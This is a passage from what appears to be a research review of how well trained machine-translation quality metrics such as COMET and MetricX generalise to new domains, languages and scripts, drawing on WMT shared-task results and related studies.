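Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, again used expert MQM ratings but cut the number of measures from 201 to 10. Some language pairs had poor references that year, and as a possible remedy they proposed building synthetic references from the systems' outputs and their MQM ratings. Trained metrics continued to do well.

By 2024, many of the competing translation systems were large language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The trained metrics had learned mostly from ratings of older systems, so they might have misjudged the new output. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) tested the metrics on English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, using whole paragraphs from news, literature, speech and, except for Japanese–Chinese, social media.

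The overall score in the next table averages system-level soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) and segment-level tie-calibrated accuracy over the three language pairs, all rated with MQM. The last column gives the same kind of average for nine language pairs rated with ESA.

| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Overall, MQM | SPA, English–German | SPA, English–Spanish | SPA, Japanese–Chinese | Overall, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
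| MetaMetrics-MT | Yes | 0.725 | 0.883 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.702 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | Yes | 0.721 | 0.874 | 0.799 | 0.897 | 0.706 |
| xCOMET | Yes | 0.719 | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.890 | 0.701 |
| GEMBA-ESA | No | 0.711 | 0.793 | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.601 |
| BLEURT-20 | Yes | 0.686 | 0.881 | 0.695 | 0.887 | 0.701 |
| Sentinel, translation only | Yes | 0.650 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.610 | 0.649 |
| YiSi-1 | No | 0.630 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.835 | 0.677 |
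| BERTScore | No | 0.617 | 0.749 | 0.587 | 0.799 | 0.656 |
| chrF | No | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.581 | 0.767 | 0.662 |
| BLEU | No | 0.589 | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 | 0.637 |
| Sentinel, source only | Yes | 0.513 | 0.406 | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.330 |

MetaMetrics-MT, which combines existing metrics with weights fitted to ratings, shared first place with MetricX-24-Hybrid and xCOMET. The organisers found no problems with using trained metrics on output from language models. On a challenge set of 137,000 items, metrics detected linguistic errors more accurately in translations by language models than in those by older neural systems. However, the main ranking did not separate the two kinds of system, so we can't tell from it whether agreement with human judgments was lower on language models alone.

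On English–Spanish, where most systems made very few errors, BLEU ranked the systems less accurately than the source-only sentinel, which gives them all the same score. chrF did about as well as the sentinel.

Among the unsupervised metrics, GEMBA-ESA was close behind the leaders on the MQM ratings. It did much worse on the ESA ratings, and the organisers suggest that ties are the likely reason. GEMBA-ESA often gives two translations the same score, while ESA raters rarely do.

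The gap between trained metrics and the older unsupervised ones was also smaller on the ESA ratings. MetricX-24-Hybrid led YiSi-1 by 0.029, compared with 0.091 on the MQM ratings. YiSi-1 ranked whole systems better than MetricX-24-Hybrid on English–Icelandic, by 0.923 to 0.847, and on English–Japanese, by 0.856 to 0.793. MetricX-24-Hybrid was ahead on single segments in all nine language pairs.

### One metric with and without ratings

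Contest entries differ in their pre-trained models, formulas and use of references, so a contest can't isolate the effect of training on ratings. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) came closer by training Prism, an existing unsupervised metric, on ratings and keeping everything else about it the same. Prism scores a translation by how probable it is as a paraphrase of the reference, and how probable the reference is as a paraphrase of the translation.

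Their ratings were MQM scores from 2020 for English–German and Chinese–English news. They turned these into about 280,000 comparisons between two translations of the same segment. Both translations in a comparison had to have scores from the same annotator. The loss resembles COMET-RANK's, but it compares Prism's average log probabilities, *H*, instead of distances. For a better translation *h*⁺, a worse one *h*⁻ and a reference *r*, it is

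$$\max\{0,\ \varepsilon - H(h^+\mid r) + H(h^-\mid r)\}$$

with ε set to 0.1. If the two translations score −0.50 and −0.55, the loss is 0.05. A matching term covers the probability of the reference given each translation. A third term keeps training the model to translate the source into the reference, so that it doesn't forget how to translate.

Training took one pass through the data and about an hour on four graphics processors. Vamvas and colleagues then tested both versions on translations from 2021, using segment-level Kendall's tau.

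| Test texts | Language pair | Pair in the training ratings? | Prism | Fine-tuned Prism | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | English–German | Yes | 0.193 | 0.253 | 0.060 |
| News | Chinese–English | Yes | 0.288 | 0.315 | 0.027 |
| News | English–Russian | No | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.013 |
| TED talks | English–German | Yes | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.027 |
| TED talks | Chinese–English | Yes | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.023 |
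| TED talks | English–Russian | No | 0.219 | 0.223 | 0.004 |

The model's size and the scoring formula stayed the same, so the gains come from the extra training, and nearly all of them come from the ratings. When the team left out the translation term, which uses no ratings, the average on news fell only from 0.268 to 0.266, compared with 0.235 for the original Prism.

The gains from fine-tuning Prism shrink as the test data becomes less like the training data. They average about 0.044 for familiar language pairs in news and 0.025 for the same pairs in TED talks. The gain almost disappears for English–Russian talks, where both the language pair and the domain were new. Fine-tuning did not make Prism worse on any of these segment-level tests, so they support only the weaker version of the second claim, that a supervised metric loses part of its advantage on unfamiliar material.

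Fine-tuning did not clearly help Prism rank whole systems. Its pairwise accuracy on news fell from 78.7% to 76.7%, but with only 13 or 14 systems per language pair, a drop of this size could easily be due to chance.

The team also replaced the human references with machine translations from systems outside the comparison, using only translations in which no annotator had marked an error. These tend to be more literal than human translations. The next table shows segment-level tau, averaged over the three language pairs, for the segments that had such a reference.

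| Test texts | References | BLEU | Prism | Fine-tuned Prism | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Human | 0.119 | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.283 |
| News | Machine | 0.112 | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| TED talks | Human | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.229 | 0.246 |
| TED talks | Machine | 0.097 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.228 |

On TED talks, using machine translations as references lowered the original Prism's correlation with human judgments by 20%, but the fine-tuned version's by only 5%. With these machine references, fine-tuning also raised the average accuracy of system rankings from 64.0% to 67.9% on news and from 53.3% to 61.1% on talks. There were some exceptions, such as English–Russian news, where the fine-tuned version was slightly less accurate than the original.

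Vamvas's team recommends avoiding such references where possible and using trained metrics where machine translation may have influenced the references. That advice matters more now that WMT plans to base any 2026 references on machine translation. However, the experiment covered only three language pairs, and nearly all the translations came from similar systems trained on similar data.

### Tests that resemble the training data

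In 2022, the contest's organisers encouraged entrants to use the MQM ratings from 2020 and 2021. Both the 2020 ratings and the 2022 test included English–German and Chinese–English news, and the annotators followed almost the same rules. A metric could therefore improve its result by learning what WMT's news translations look like and how WMT's annotators tend to score them. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues acknowledged that trained metrics appear to overfit WMT's usual domains, citing the biomedical test by Zouhar's team.

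Sellam and colleagues had already tested the effect of such a mismatch by training BLEURT mostly on the worse translations from 2017 and testing it mostly on the better ones, making the split more extreme in steps. Without its synthetic stage, BLEURT soon fell below BERTScore and then below BLEU, whereas with that stage it fell below them only at the most extreme setting. The mismatch was not the only cause, because the extreme settings also left much less training data, as little as 11.9% of the original ratings.

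Another doubt is that a trained metric can evidently beat some unsupervised ones under WMT's measures without comparing meanings. The translation-only sentinel from Perrella and colleagues can't check meaning, but it scored 0.650 overall in 2024, ahead of the unsupervised metrics YiSi-1 and BERTScore. Some of this is legitimate, because clumsy wording often signals a bad translation.

Comparing the 2024 language pairs can test part of the confound. English–German had several years of MQM ratings, but English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese had no fine-tuning data, according to the organisers. xCOMET ranked systems much better than GEMBA-ESA did on English–German, but GEMBA-ESA did better on both new pairs. The organisers suggest that the lack of training data may have put the trained metrics at a disadvantage.

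The missing data made no such difference to the comparison with older unsupervised metrics. xCOMET's SPA was higher than YiSi-1's by 0.146 on English–German, 0.182 on English–Spanish and 0.055 on Japanese–Chinese. Ratings for a particular language pair therefore can't explain the whole lead, although the trained metrics had learned from news translations in other languages.

BLEURT-20 provides a stricter check because its developers trained it only on DA ratings from 2015 to 2019. By 2024, the rating protocol had changed to MQM, the segments were paragraphs, and language models had replaced many of the older systems. BLEURT-20 still scored 0.686 overall, compared with 0.630 for YiSi-1 and 0.589 for BLEU. Its training data may have shared the news domain and some languages with the 2024 test, but it did not reflect the MQM annotators' habits or include output from the new systems.

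A larger model did not make up for Prism's lack of training on ratings. The 2024 organisers ran Prism on the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model. It scored 0.642 and 0.646 overall, below BLEURT-20, which uses a much smaller model. GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a language model for a judgment instead of measuring likelihood, reached 0.711 without being trained on ratings.

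## Unseen domains and languages

One metric can generalise better than another in two senses: it may lose less agreement with human ratings when the material changes, or it may agree more closely with human ratings on the new material. Suppose a supervised metric's correlation with human ratings falls from 0.35 on news to 0.28 on legal texts, while an unsupervised metric's stays at 0.22. The unsupervised metric generalises better in the first sense, but the supervised one is still the better choice for scoring legal texts.

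If $A_S$ and $A_U$ are the supervised and unsupervised metrics' agreement with people on some material, the supervised metric's lead is

$$L = A_S - A_U$$

In the example, the lead shrinks from 0.13 to 0.06. This fits the weaker claim about generalisation, but the stronger claim requires a negative lead. Comparing leads also accounts for cases where the new material is harder for every metric, for instance because most of its translations are about equally good.

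### Biomedical translations

WMT's organisers claimed that trained metrics are robust across domains. To test this, Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 MQM judgments of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. The translations came from 21 entrants to a 2021 WMT biomedical contest. The contest's references were abstracts of academic papers, which non-native speakers or translation programs may have written, so the team commissioned new ones from professionals. A second group marked errors in the new references and a third corrected them. The 46 annotators all had experience with biomedical texts, and a single annotator rated all the translations of each document.

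The biomedical translations contained fewer errors than WMT's, but a larger share of them were serious. People found no error in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% at WMT in 2022. Of the errors they found, 52% were major or critical, compared with 26% at WMT. Such differences affect every metric's correlation, so Zouhar's team measured each metric's gain over the average correlation of BLEU, chrF and TER. That average was 0.142 on WMT data and 0.168 on biomedical data. The table shows segment-level Kendall's tau and the gains.

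| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-21, MQM version | Yes | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET-21, DA version | Yes | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| UniTE | Yes | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.081 |
| COMET-QE, reference-free | Yes | 0.294 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
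| BLEURT | Yes | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| GEMBA | No | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism with a reference | No | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Prism without a reference | No | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |

Every supervised metric's gain shrank by 0.05 to 0.14. BERTScore's gain shrank by less than 0.02, Prism's gain with a reference stayed the same, and reference-free Prism went from below the baseline to well above it. This is good evidence for the weaker claim.

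GEMBA is an exception to this pattern. Its whole gain disappeared on medical translations, even though nobody had fitted it to ratings for this task. Its closed model's training data may have included WMT's ratings, which would have inflated its WMT result, or GEMBA may be less accurate on medical translations.

In absolute terms, the DA version of COMET-21 was still the best metric on biomedical texts, at 0.284, followed by reference-free Prism at 0.267. The MQM version of COMET-21, which was the best on WMT data, scored only 0.249. COMET-QE and BLEURT scored below BERTScore, and BLEURT also scored below BLEU. The stronger claim therefore holds for several supervised metrics but not for the best one, and a user with no biomedical ratings could not have known which metrics it held for.

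### How far the biomedical result goes

The gains depend on the assumption that overlap metrics work equally well in every domain. But of the three metrics in the baseline, BLEU's tau rose from 0.134 on WMT data to 0.213 on biomedical data, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. Using TER alone as the baseline would have increased the gain of COMET-21's DA version from 0.169 to 0.184. Using BLEU alone would have reduced BERTScore's gain from 0.082 to 0.014.

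Comparing two metrics directly avoids this problem, because subtracting the same baseline from both doesn't change the difference between them. The DA version of COMET-21 led BERTScore by 0.093 on WMT data and by 0.057 on biomedical data. For the MQM version, the lead fell from 0.112 to 0.022. The weaker claim therefore holds without the baseline, although it still assumes that a given gap in tau means the same on both datasets.

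Biomedicine is also only one domain, and its vocabulary is not especially far from that of WMT's four domains. Zouhar's team measured the overlap between two domains as the number of words they share divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. Biomedical texts had an average overlap of 0.436 with WMT's domains, compared with averages of 0.486 to 0.582 among those four. But WMT's news and online shopping texts overlapped by only 0.349, less than biomedical texts did with any of the four.

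Besides domain, the two tests differed in their annotators, translation systems and language pairs, with three pairs in the WMT data and 11 in the biomedical data. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier studies of unseen domains in general. They recommend comparing a metric's agreement with people against the agreement between people on the same texts. In a chemical domain that was new to the metrics, they found agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics and 0.96 between annotators, so the metrics evidently had a lot of room to improve there. But a similar gap could exist on familiar texts, so the evidence about generalisation is how the gap changes from one domain to another.

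### Why COMET lost ground

Zouhar's team ran further experiments on three of the language pairs to find out why COMET's lead shrank. They retrained COMET with different numbers of passes through the data to test whether it had at first scored biomedical texts well, then lost this ability through too much training on WMT ratings. After one pass through the DA ratings, COMET had a tau of 0.324 on WMT data and 0.282 on biomedical data. After eight more passes, through the MQM ratings, the values were 0.323 and 0.270. Biomedical performance did not drop sharply, so COMET had been weaker on these texts from the start.

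The same experiment shows that WMT's ratings are useful outside their own domains. Before COMET was trained on any ratings, when its regressor still had random weights, tau was 0.118 on WMT data and 0.071 on biomedical data. The first pass through the DA ratings raised both by about 0.21, so much of what COMET learns from rated news seems to apply to medicine as well.

Another possible cause was that the pre-trained model, XLM-RoBERTa, had been trained on too little medical text. But further training on medical documents, including three million lines of English–German text, improved BERTScore and made COMET slightly worse. Prism also generally improved with a better translation model. XLM-RoBERTa evidently benefited from the medical text, but COMET's training on WMT ratings did not preserve that benefit.

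Adding biomedical judgments to COMET's training raised its tau on biomedical texts from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments and to 0.328 with 6,000, averaged over eight training runs. The first 1,000 judgments brought more than half of the improvement. The improvement rules out the idea that COMET's design is unsuited to biomedical texts.

These results suggest that the ratings are the cause, but they don't separate the effect of the domain from that of the annotators. Each language pair had only two to four annotators, so the added ratings probably came from the same people as the test ratings. COMET may have learned both how these annotators score and what a good medical translation looks like. The improvement might be smaller if the metric were used to predict the scores of a different group of annotators.

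### Translations better than those in training

The texts can also stay the same while the translations improve. Sellam and colleagues studied this case by training BLEURT on worse translations than they tested it on. They chose the 2017 data because each translation had 15 ratings, which left very little random error. They set how extreme the selection was with a skew factor, which they varied separately for the training and test data.

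Skewing only the test data towards good translations lowered agreement with human judgments for every metric, including BLEU and BERTScore. Good translations differ less from one another, so they are harder to rank. This fall is not a failure to generalise from training data, since it also affects BLEU, which has none. Someone who tracked only COMET or BLEURT as translation systems improved could easily mistake it for poor generalisation.

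Skewing the training data affected only BLEURT. Without pre-training on synthetic data, BLEURT agreed with human ratings less than BERTScore did at a skew factor of 1.0, and less than BLEU did from 1.5 upward. With that pre-training, it fell below both only at 3.0. Both versions learned from the same ratings, so how developers train a supervised metric can matter as much as whether it is supervised.

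### African languages

A new language may be scarce or absent in the model's pre-training data as well as missing from the ratings. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on SSA-MTE, which contains 12,768 rated translations from English, French and Portuguese into 11 African languages, including Amharic, Twi, Wolof and Emakhuwa. The source texts are news, a domain that WMT's ratings cover well. For each translation, one rater marked the errors and then scored how well it conveyed the source's meaning. The table gives the average segment-level Spearman correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores.

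| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-COMET | Yes, including SSA-MTE ratings | 0.630 |
| AfriCOMET-1.1 | Yes | 0.552 |
| chrF | No | 0.506 |
| MetricX-25, reference-based version | Yes | 0.490 |
| YiSi-1 | No | 0.460 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.425 |
| BLEU | No | 0.389 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.363 |
| COMETKiwi-22, reference-free | Yes | 0.244 |
| Polycand-2 | Yes | 0.132 |
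| Sentinel, translation only | Yes | 0.102 |

chrF, which only compares sequences of characters, beat COMET-22 by 0.143 and was slightly ahead of MetricX-25, whose underlying model has 12 billion parameters. Polycand-2, a COMET variant that also sees two other translations of the same source, did little better than the sentinel, which can't check meaning at all. For these metrics the stronger claim is true, and someone who replaced chrF with COMET-22 for these languages, following the usual advice, would have made the evaluation worse.

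AfriCOMET-1.1 shows that training on ratings does not always lead to this result. It has the same design as COMET-22 but uses AfroXLMR-76L, a pre-trained model adapted to African languages. Its average was 0.189 higher than COMET-22's, and it beat every unsupervised metric in the comparison. It was not trained on the SSA-MTE training set, and the earlier African dataset, AfriMTE, had no ratings for training.

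This differs from the biomedical experiment, in which a better pre-trained model did not improve COMET. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on a great deal of English and German text, so it can represent a medical sentence in those languages fairly well even if its training data included few of them. It was trained on far less Twi or Luo, and a regressor can't learn to detect errors that the vectors don't represent. The main limitation was probably too few ratings in the biomedical case and the pre-trained model's poor representation of the language here.

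SSA-COMET adds SSA-MTE's own training ratings to the AfriCOMET recipe, which also raised the average, from 0.552 to 0.630. Because the training and test ratings came from the same project, some of this gain may again reflect the raters' habits.

chrF may owe part of its success to the test set. For English and French sources, the systems ranged from GPT-4o to a 2021 translation model with 418 million parameters, so some translations were probably very bad, and character overlap is enough to tell a very bad translation from a good one. The references were professional translations, which many users working in these languages don't have. Without a reference, chrF can't produce a score, and COMETKiwi-22's 0.244 is a poor substitute.

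The averages also combine very different results for individual languages. Averaged over metrics, the correlation was 0.491 for Portuguese–Nyanja and only 0.147 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa. At that level, neither kind of metric can be much use for Emakhuwa.

Most of the world's language pairs have no human ratings to test metrics against. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ran nine reference-free scorers on professional translations in 41,412 translation directions, expecting a reliable scorer to give values near 1. MetricX-24 had the highest average, 0.623, followed closely by Qwen3-4B, a small language model used with prompting alone, at 0.616. COMETKiwi and xCOMET averaged about 0.33 and 0.32. All kinds of scorer gave higher scores when their documentation listed the target language as supported.

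This test can reveal scorers that wrongly reject good translations, but a program that gave every text a 1 would get a perfect score. Qwen3-14B averaged 0.488, well below the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the averages partly reflect each model's tendency to give high scores.

### Scripts and tokenisers

Writing the same words in a different script can change a metric's score. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, took 1,400 rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages and used a program to convert the translations and references into Latin letters. The content stayed the same, so they kept the original human ratings and compared them with COMET-22's scores before and after the conversion. They again measured agreement by Spearman's correlation on single segments.

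| Language | Mean COMET score, native script | Mean COMET score, Latin script | Agreement, native script | Agreement, Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

In the native scripts, COMET agreed with the raters better than the five other metrics did in all five languages. Its agreement also fell the most in Latin script, by 0.19 to 0.39, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for BLEURT, 0.04 to 0.06 for BERTScore, and less than 0.07 for BLEU, chrF and TER. COMET therefore generalised best to the native-script texts, which are themselves far from most of WMT's data, but was the least robust to the change of script. These drops alone don't determine which metric is best on Latin-script text, because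 COMET started from a higher level.

Salvin and Hingmire attribute the losses to COMET's tokeniser. It split Tamil words into 78% more pieces when they were written in Latin script instead of Tamil script, and by their estimate each piece carried 68% less information. This can't easily explain why BERTScore lost so little, since it also relies on a tokeniser and a pre-trained model. COMET and BLEURT, which lost the most, are the only two of the metrics trained on ratings. A regressor trained on vectors from normally written text may respond unpredictably to unusual ones, whereas BERTScore compares two texts that have both changed in the same way.

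Nobody rated the Latin-script versions directly, and the conversion program makes spelling mistakes. Salvin and Hingmire argue that such mistakes would have lowered every metric's agreement with human judgments by a similar amount. That is plausible, but agreement could have fallen further for metrics that started with higher agreement.

The average score is a poor check on a metric, as the Marathi results show. The average hardly moved, yet agreement with raters fell by 0.209. Scores for translations with the least severe errors fell by 3.7 points on average, while scores for those with the most severe errors rose by 2.6. The metric's score for one translation rose from 36.6 to 62.7, although raters had given it 0 out of 25.

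Differences between scripts also make scores hard to compare across languages. Raters found no errors in the Malayalam or Hindi translations of "Hydrogen ions are protons that had their electrons stripped off them", but COMET gave the Malayalam 95.6 and the Hindi 33.0. Salvin and Hingmire propose replacing each score with the one at the same percentile of a shared distribution. For example, a segment that scores higher than 80% of the others in its language and script gets the shared distribution's 80th-percentile score. Over all ten combinations of language and script, this raised the pooled correlation from 0.300 to 0.399.

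Within one language and script, the correction can't improve Spearman's correlation, because it never changes the order of the scores. It also assumes that the translations are about equally good in every language, so it would erase any real difference in quality. Salvin and Hingmire trained a second model on measurements of how the tokeniser had split each text, to recover some of the lost ordering. On languages left out of its training, it recovered an average of 17% of the lost agreement, but it made the Marathi results worse.

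Tokenisers can also remove information completely. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a paper titled *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes*. French typography, for example, requires a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, and professional translators notice when it is missing. COMETKiwi gave a French sentence 84.83 both with and without the space because its tokeniser drops that character before the model sees the text, so training on ratings could not teach the model the difference.

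### Material on which both kinds fail

Unsupervised metrics do not always generalise better than supervised ones to unusual texts. *Mitrasamgraha*, a 2026 paper about a dataset of classical Sanskrit, compared metrics with two experts' assessments of 100 English translations. It reports only weak correlations for BLEU and chrF, which are not trained on WMT ratings.

Both supervised and unsupervised metrics did poorly on internet memes. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compares several ways of having AI translate Russian memes into English, some of which include an analysis of the joke first. Scores from three neural quality-estimation metrics, and from a language model prompted to judge the whole text, had near-zero or negative correlations on average with a human evaluator's scores. On the meme passages alone, the three metrics tended to rank translation without the analysis among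 the best methods and translation with it among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. They gave higher scores to wording close to the source, which is usually a good sign in news but often a bad one in a joke. The study used one evaluator and a small number of translation methods. The metrics also had no reference translation, and with one they might have scored acceptable free translations higher.

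Localisation, the adaptation of software, manuals and marketing for other countries, is a less extreme example with much more data. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested whether reference-free metrics score a translation higher after a professional has corrected it. COMETKiwi scored the corrected version higher 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. On pairs of translations from WMT 2024, it agreed with human ratings about which was better 66.2% of the time. GEMBA, which used GPT-4.1, did worse on both tests.

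The corrections are an imperfect standard. When German-speaking annotators compared a sample of machine translations with the human corrections, they preferred the correction 61% of the time and the machine translation 14%, and rated the rest as ties. A perfect judge of quality would therefore choose the correction much more often than COMETKiwi did, though not every time.

GEMBA agreed with human scores much better than COMETKiwi did on a second test, reversing the result of the first. For this test, Hämmerl's team had professionals score translations of 300 segments into ten languages, with one translation per segment in each language. The first test involved choosing the better of two translations of the same source, whereas the second compared translations of different sources, so neither metric generalised better to localisation in every respect.

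### Adapting a supervised metric

Developers can use data from a new domain to improve a supervised metric there, as the 1,000 biomedical judgments improved COMET. Few companies collect such judgments, but many translation companies already have large collections of machine translations that their staff have corrected. Hämmerl and colleagues turned such corrections into two kinds of training data for COMETKiwi.

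For the first kind, they treated each correction as better than the original machine translation. As with COMET-RANK, the loss falls to zero once the better version's metric score is higher by a fixed margin, here 0.02.

For the second kind, they gave the machine translation an artificial score based on comparing it with the correction using chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. A wrong digit changes very few characters, so they subtracted another 20 points whenever the translator had to fix a number, a web address or an item that should have stayed untranslated. They then trained COMETKiwi to predict these scores by regression. The table compares training on 15,000 examples of either kind alone with training on a mixture of 10,000 scores and 5,000 preferences. All three retrained versions also use a tokeniser that preserves special spaces.

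| Training | Chooses the correction, localisation | Chooses the better translation, WMT 2024 | Kendall's tau with professionals, localisation | Score on ACES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMETKiwi | 53.1% | 66.2% | 0.107 | 17.94 |
| Artificial scores only | 51.1% | 65.5% | 0.145 | 14.58 |
| Preferences only | 66.9% | 63.9% | 0.044 | 3.67 |
| Both | 59.6% | 67.6% | 0.135 | 11.97 |

Training on preferences alone brought the largest improvement on the corrections, 13.8 points. But the loss only requires a gap of 0.02 between the scores of the two versions, and after training, nearly all of COMETKiwi's scores fell in a band about 0.04 wide. This made its scores for different sources almost impossible to compare, and tau fell to 0.044. Training on the artificial scores kept the metric's scores spread out but did little to improve how it ranked two versions.

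The mixture improved on the original COMETKiwi in three of the four columns, but its score fell by a third on ACES, a large collection of translations with deliberate accuracy errors. Adapting the metric to one domain therefore weakened its general ability to detect errors. Replacing part of the localisation data with WMT ratings limited that loss but also reduced the gain on the corrections. A developer who adapts a metric this way should probably keep the original for other work.

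Some mistakes are too rare in real corrections for a metric to learn from them. Hämmerl's team built a test of such cases, including long numbers with a wrong digit, missing spaces, and headings that should have stayed in capitals. On the version made from public data, the original COMETKiwi was right 30.1% of the time and the mixture was right 46.3% of the time, both worse than guessing. After the team added 5,000 artificial training pairs that broke the same rules, accuracy rose to 86.1%.

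The artificial pairs came from the same procedure as the test, so a high score was expected. The pairs also slightly reduced the metric's accuracy on ordinary corrections, perhaps because translators don't apply these rules consistently. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that hand-written checks may remain useful alongside the metric for mistakes this well defined. A rule that compares the digits in the source and the translation needs no ratings and works the same way in a medical abstract and a user manual.

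## Shared tasks with harder texts and more languages

In 2025 and 2026, WMT tested metrics on longer texts, harder sources and more languages with few or no past ratings. Metrics not trained on ratings did best in both years. In 2025, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than COMET and MetricX did, and in 2026 prompted language models led by a wide margin. However, too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of training on ratings in either year.

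### The 2025 results

For 2025, the organisers used a program to estimate how hard each source text would be to translate, and chose the difficult ones. The texts came from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts, and a typical segment was about a paragraph long. The language pairs included English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. Raters used ESA for 14 of the 16 pairs and MQM for the other two, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean.

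Lavie and colleagues evaluated the metrics with tie-calibrated accuracy on segments and soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) on systems. The table gives averages over the 14 pairs with references. GEMBA-v2 prompts GPT-4.1 mini, and both versions of TASER prompt OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Uses a reference? | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | No | Yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
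| chrF | No | Yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | No | Yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER-Ref | No | Yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | No | Yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | Yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | Yes | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | No | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Yes | No | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| TASER-No-Ref | No | No | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel, translation only | Yes | No | 0.494 | 0.572 |
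| GPT-4.1 | No | No | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Yes | No | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Claude 4 | No | No | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel, source only | Yes | No | 0.193 | 0.509 |

A year earlier, MetricX had been ahead of YiSi-1 under both rating protocols. Now even BLEU was slightly ahead of MetricX-25-Ref on segments. The differences on segments were small. COMET-22 was only 0.019 behind YiSi-1 on segments, but 0.082 behind on whole systems.

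GPT-4.1 was best at ranking whole systems, but on segments it scored below the translation-only sentinel, which can't check meaning. Ties are probably part of the reason. The source-only sentinel, which ties every pair, has an accuracy of 0.193, so raters tied only about 19% of pairs. A prompted model that gave equal scores to 40% of pairs would therefore be wrong on at least 21% of all pairs. These ties matter much less in a system's average score.

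Lavie's team also estimated how large a difference between two systems' metric scores must be to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant, and how large it must be for an 80% chance that the human ratings differ significantly too. These thresholds are 0.87 and 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.0041 and 0.017 for COMET-22, and 0.0046 and 0.048 for COMETKiwi, whose second threshold is about ten times its first. A significance test on a metric's own scores can't detect a steady bias in the metric.

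### Explaining the lead of the older metrics

The organisers recalculated the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy to find out whether SPA had produced the surprising ranking. chrF fell from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.701, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849. The choice between the two statistics therefore explains almost none of the surprising ranking at the system level. This check doesn't cover the segment-level statistic, which had put the translation-only sentinel above COMET-22 on 2024 data.

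Part of the system-level gap arose because developers had tuned some of the translation systems on metrics like COMET. The organisers suggest that the rest may come from longer segments, harder sources, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality, but they do not separate the effects of these causes. In their conclusion, they also suggest the move to ESA ratings for most pairs as a cause.

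Some evidence suggests that length is not the main cause. One 2025 entry, SEGALE-QE, splits both texts into sentences, aligns them, scores each pair with MetricX and averages the results. This should have helped if long inputs were the main problem for MetricX, but SEGALE-QE scored 0.509 on segments and 0.654 on systems, slightly below MetricX-25-QE. The comparison is loose because alignment adds its own errors and the two entries may differ in other ways.

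The wider range of languages is a more convincing cause. COMET-22 was trained on ratings collected for WMT between 2017 and 2019 and on one other collection, and many of the 2025 language pairs were new to the contest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the systems for Bhojpuri and Maasai with chrF++ alone because the organisers weren't sure that their usual metrics were reliable for those languages. In 2024, MetricX's lead over YiSi-1 was much smaller on the nine ESA-rated pairs than on the three MQM-rated pairs, which may have been an early sign of the change.

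The way the organisers chose texts for rating may also have helped chrF. To avoid paying people to compare near-identical translations, they had raters assess only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Character overlap therefore varied more between systems on these texts than it would have on a random sample. Nobody has measured how much this helped chrF, and it would not explain why YiSi-1, which compares embeddings, came first.

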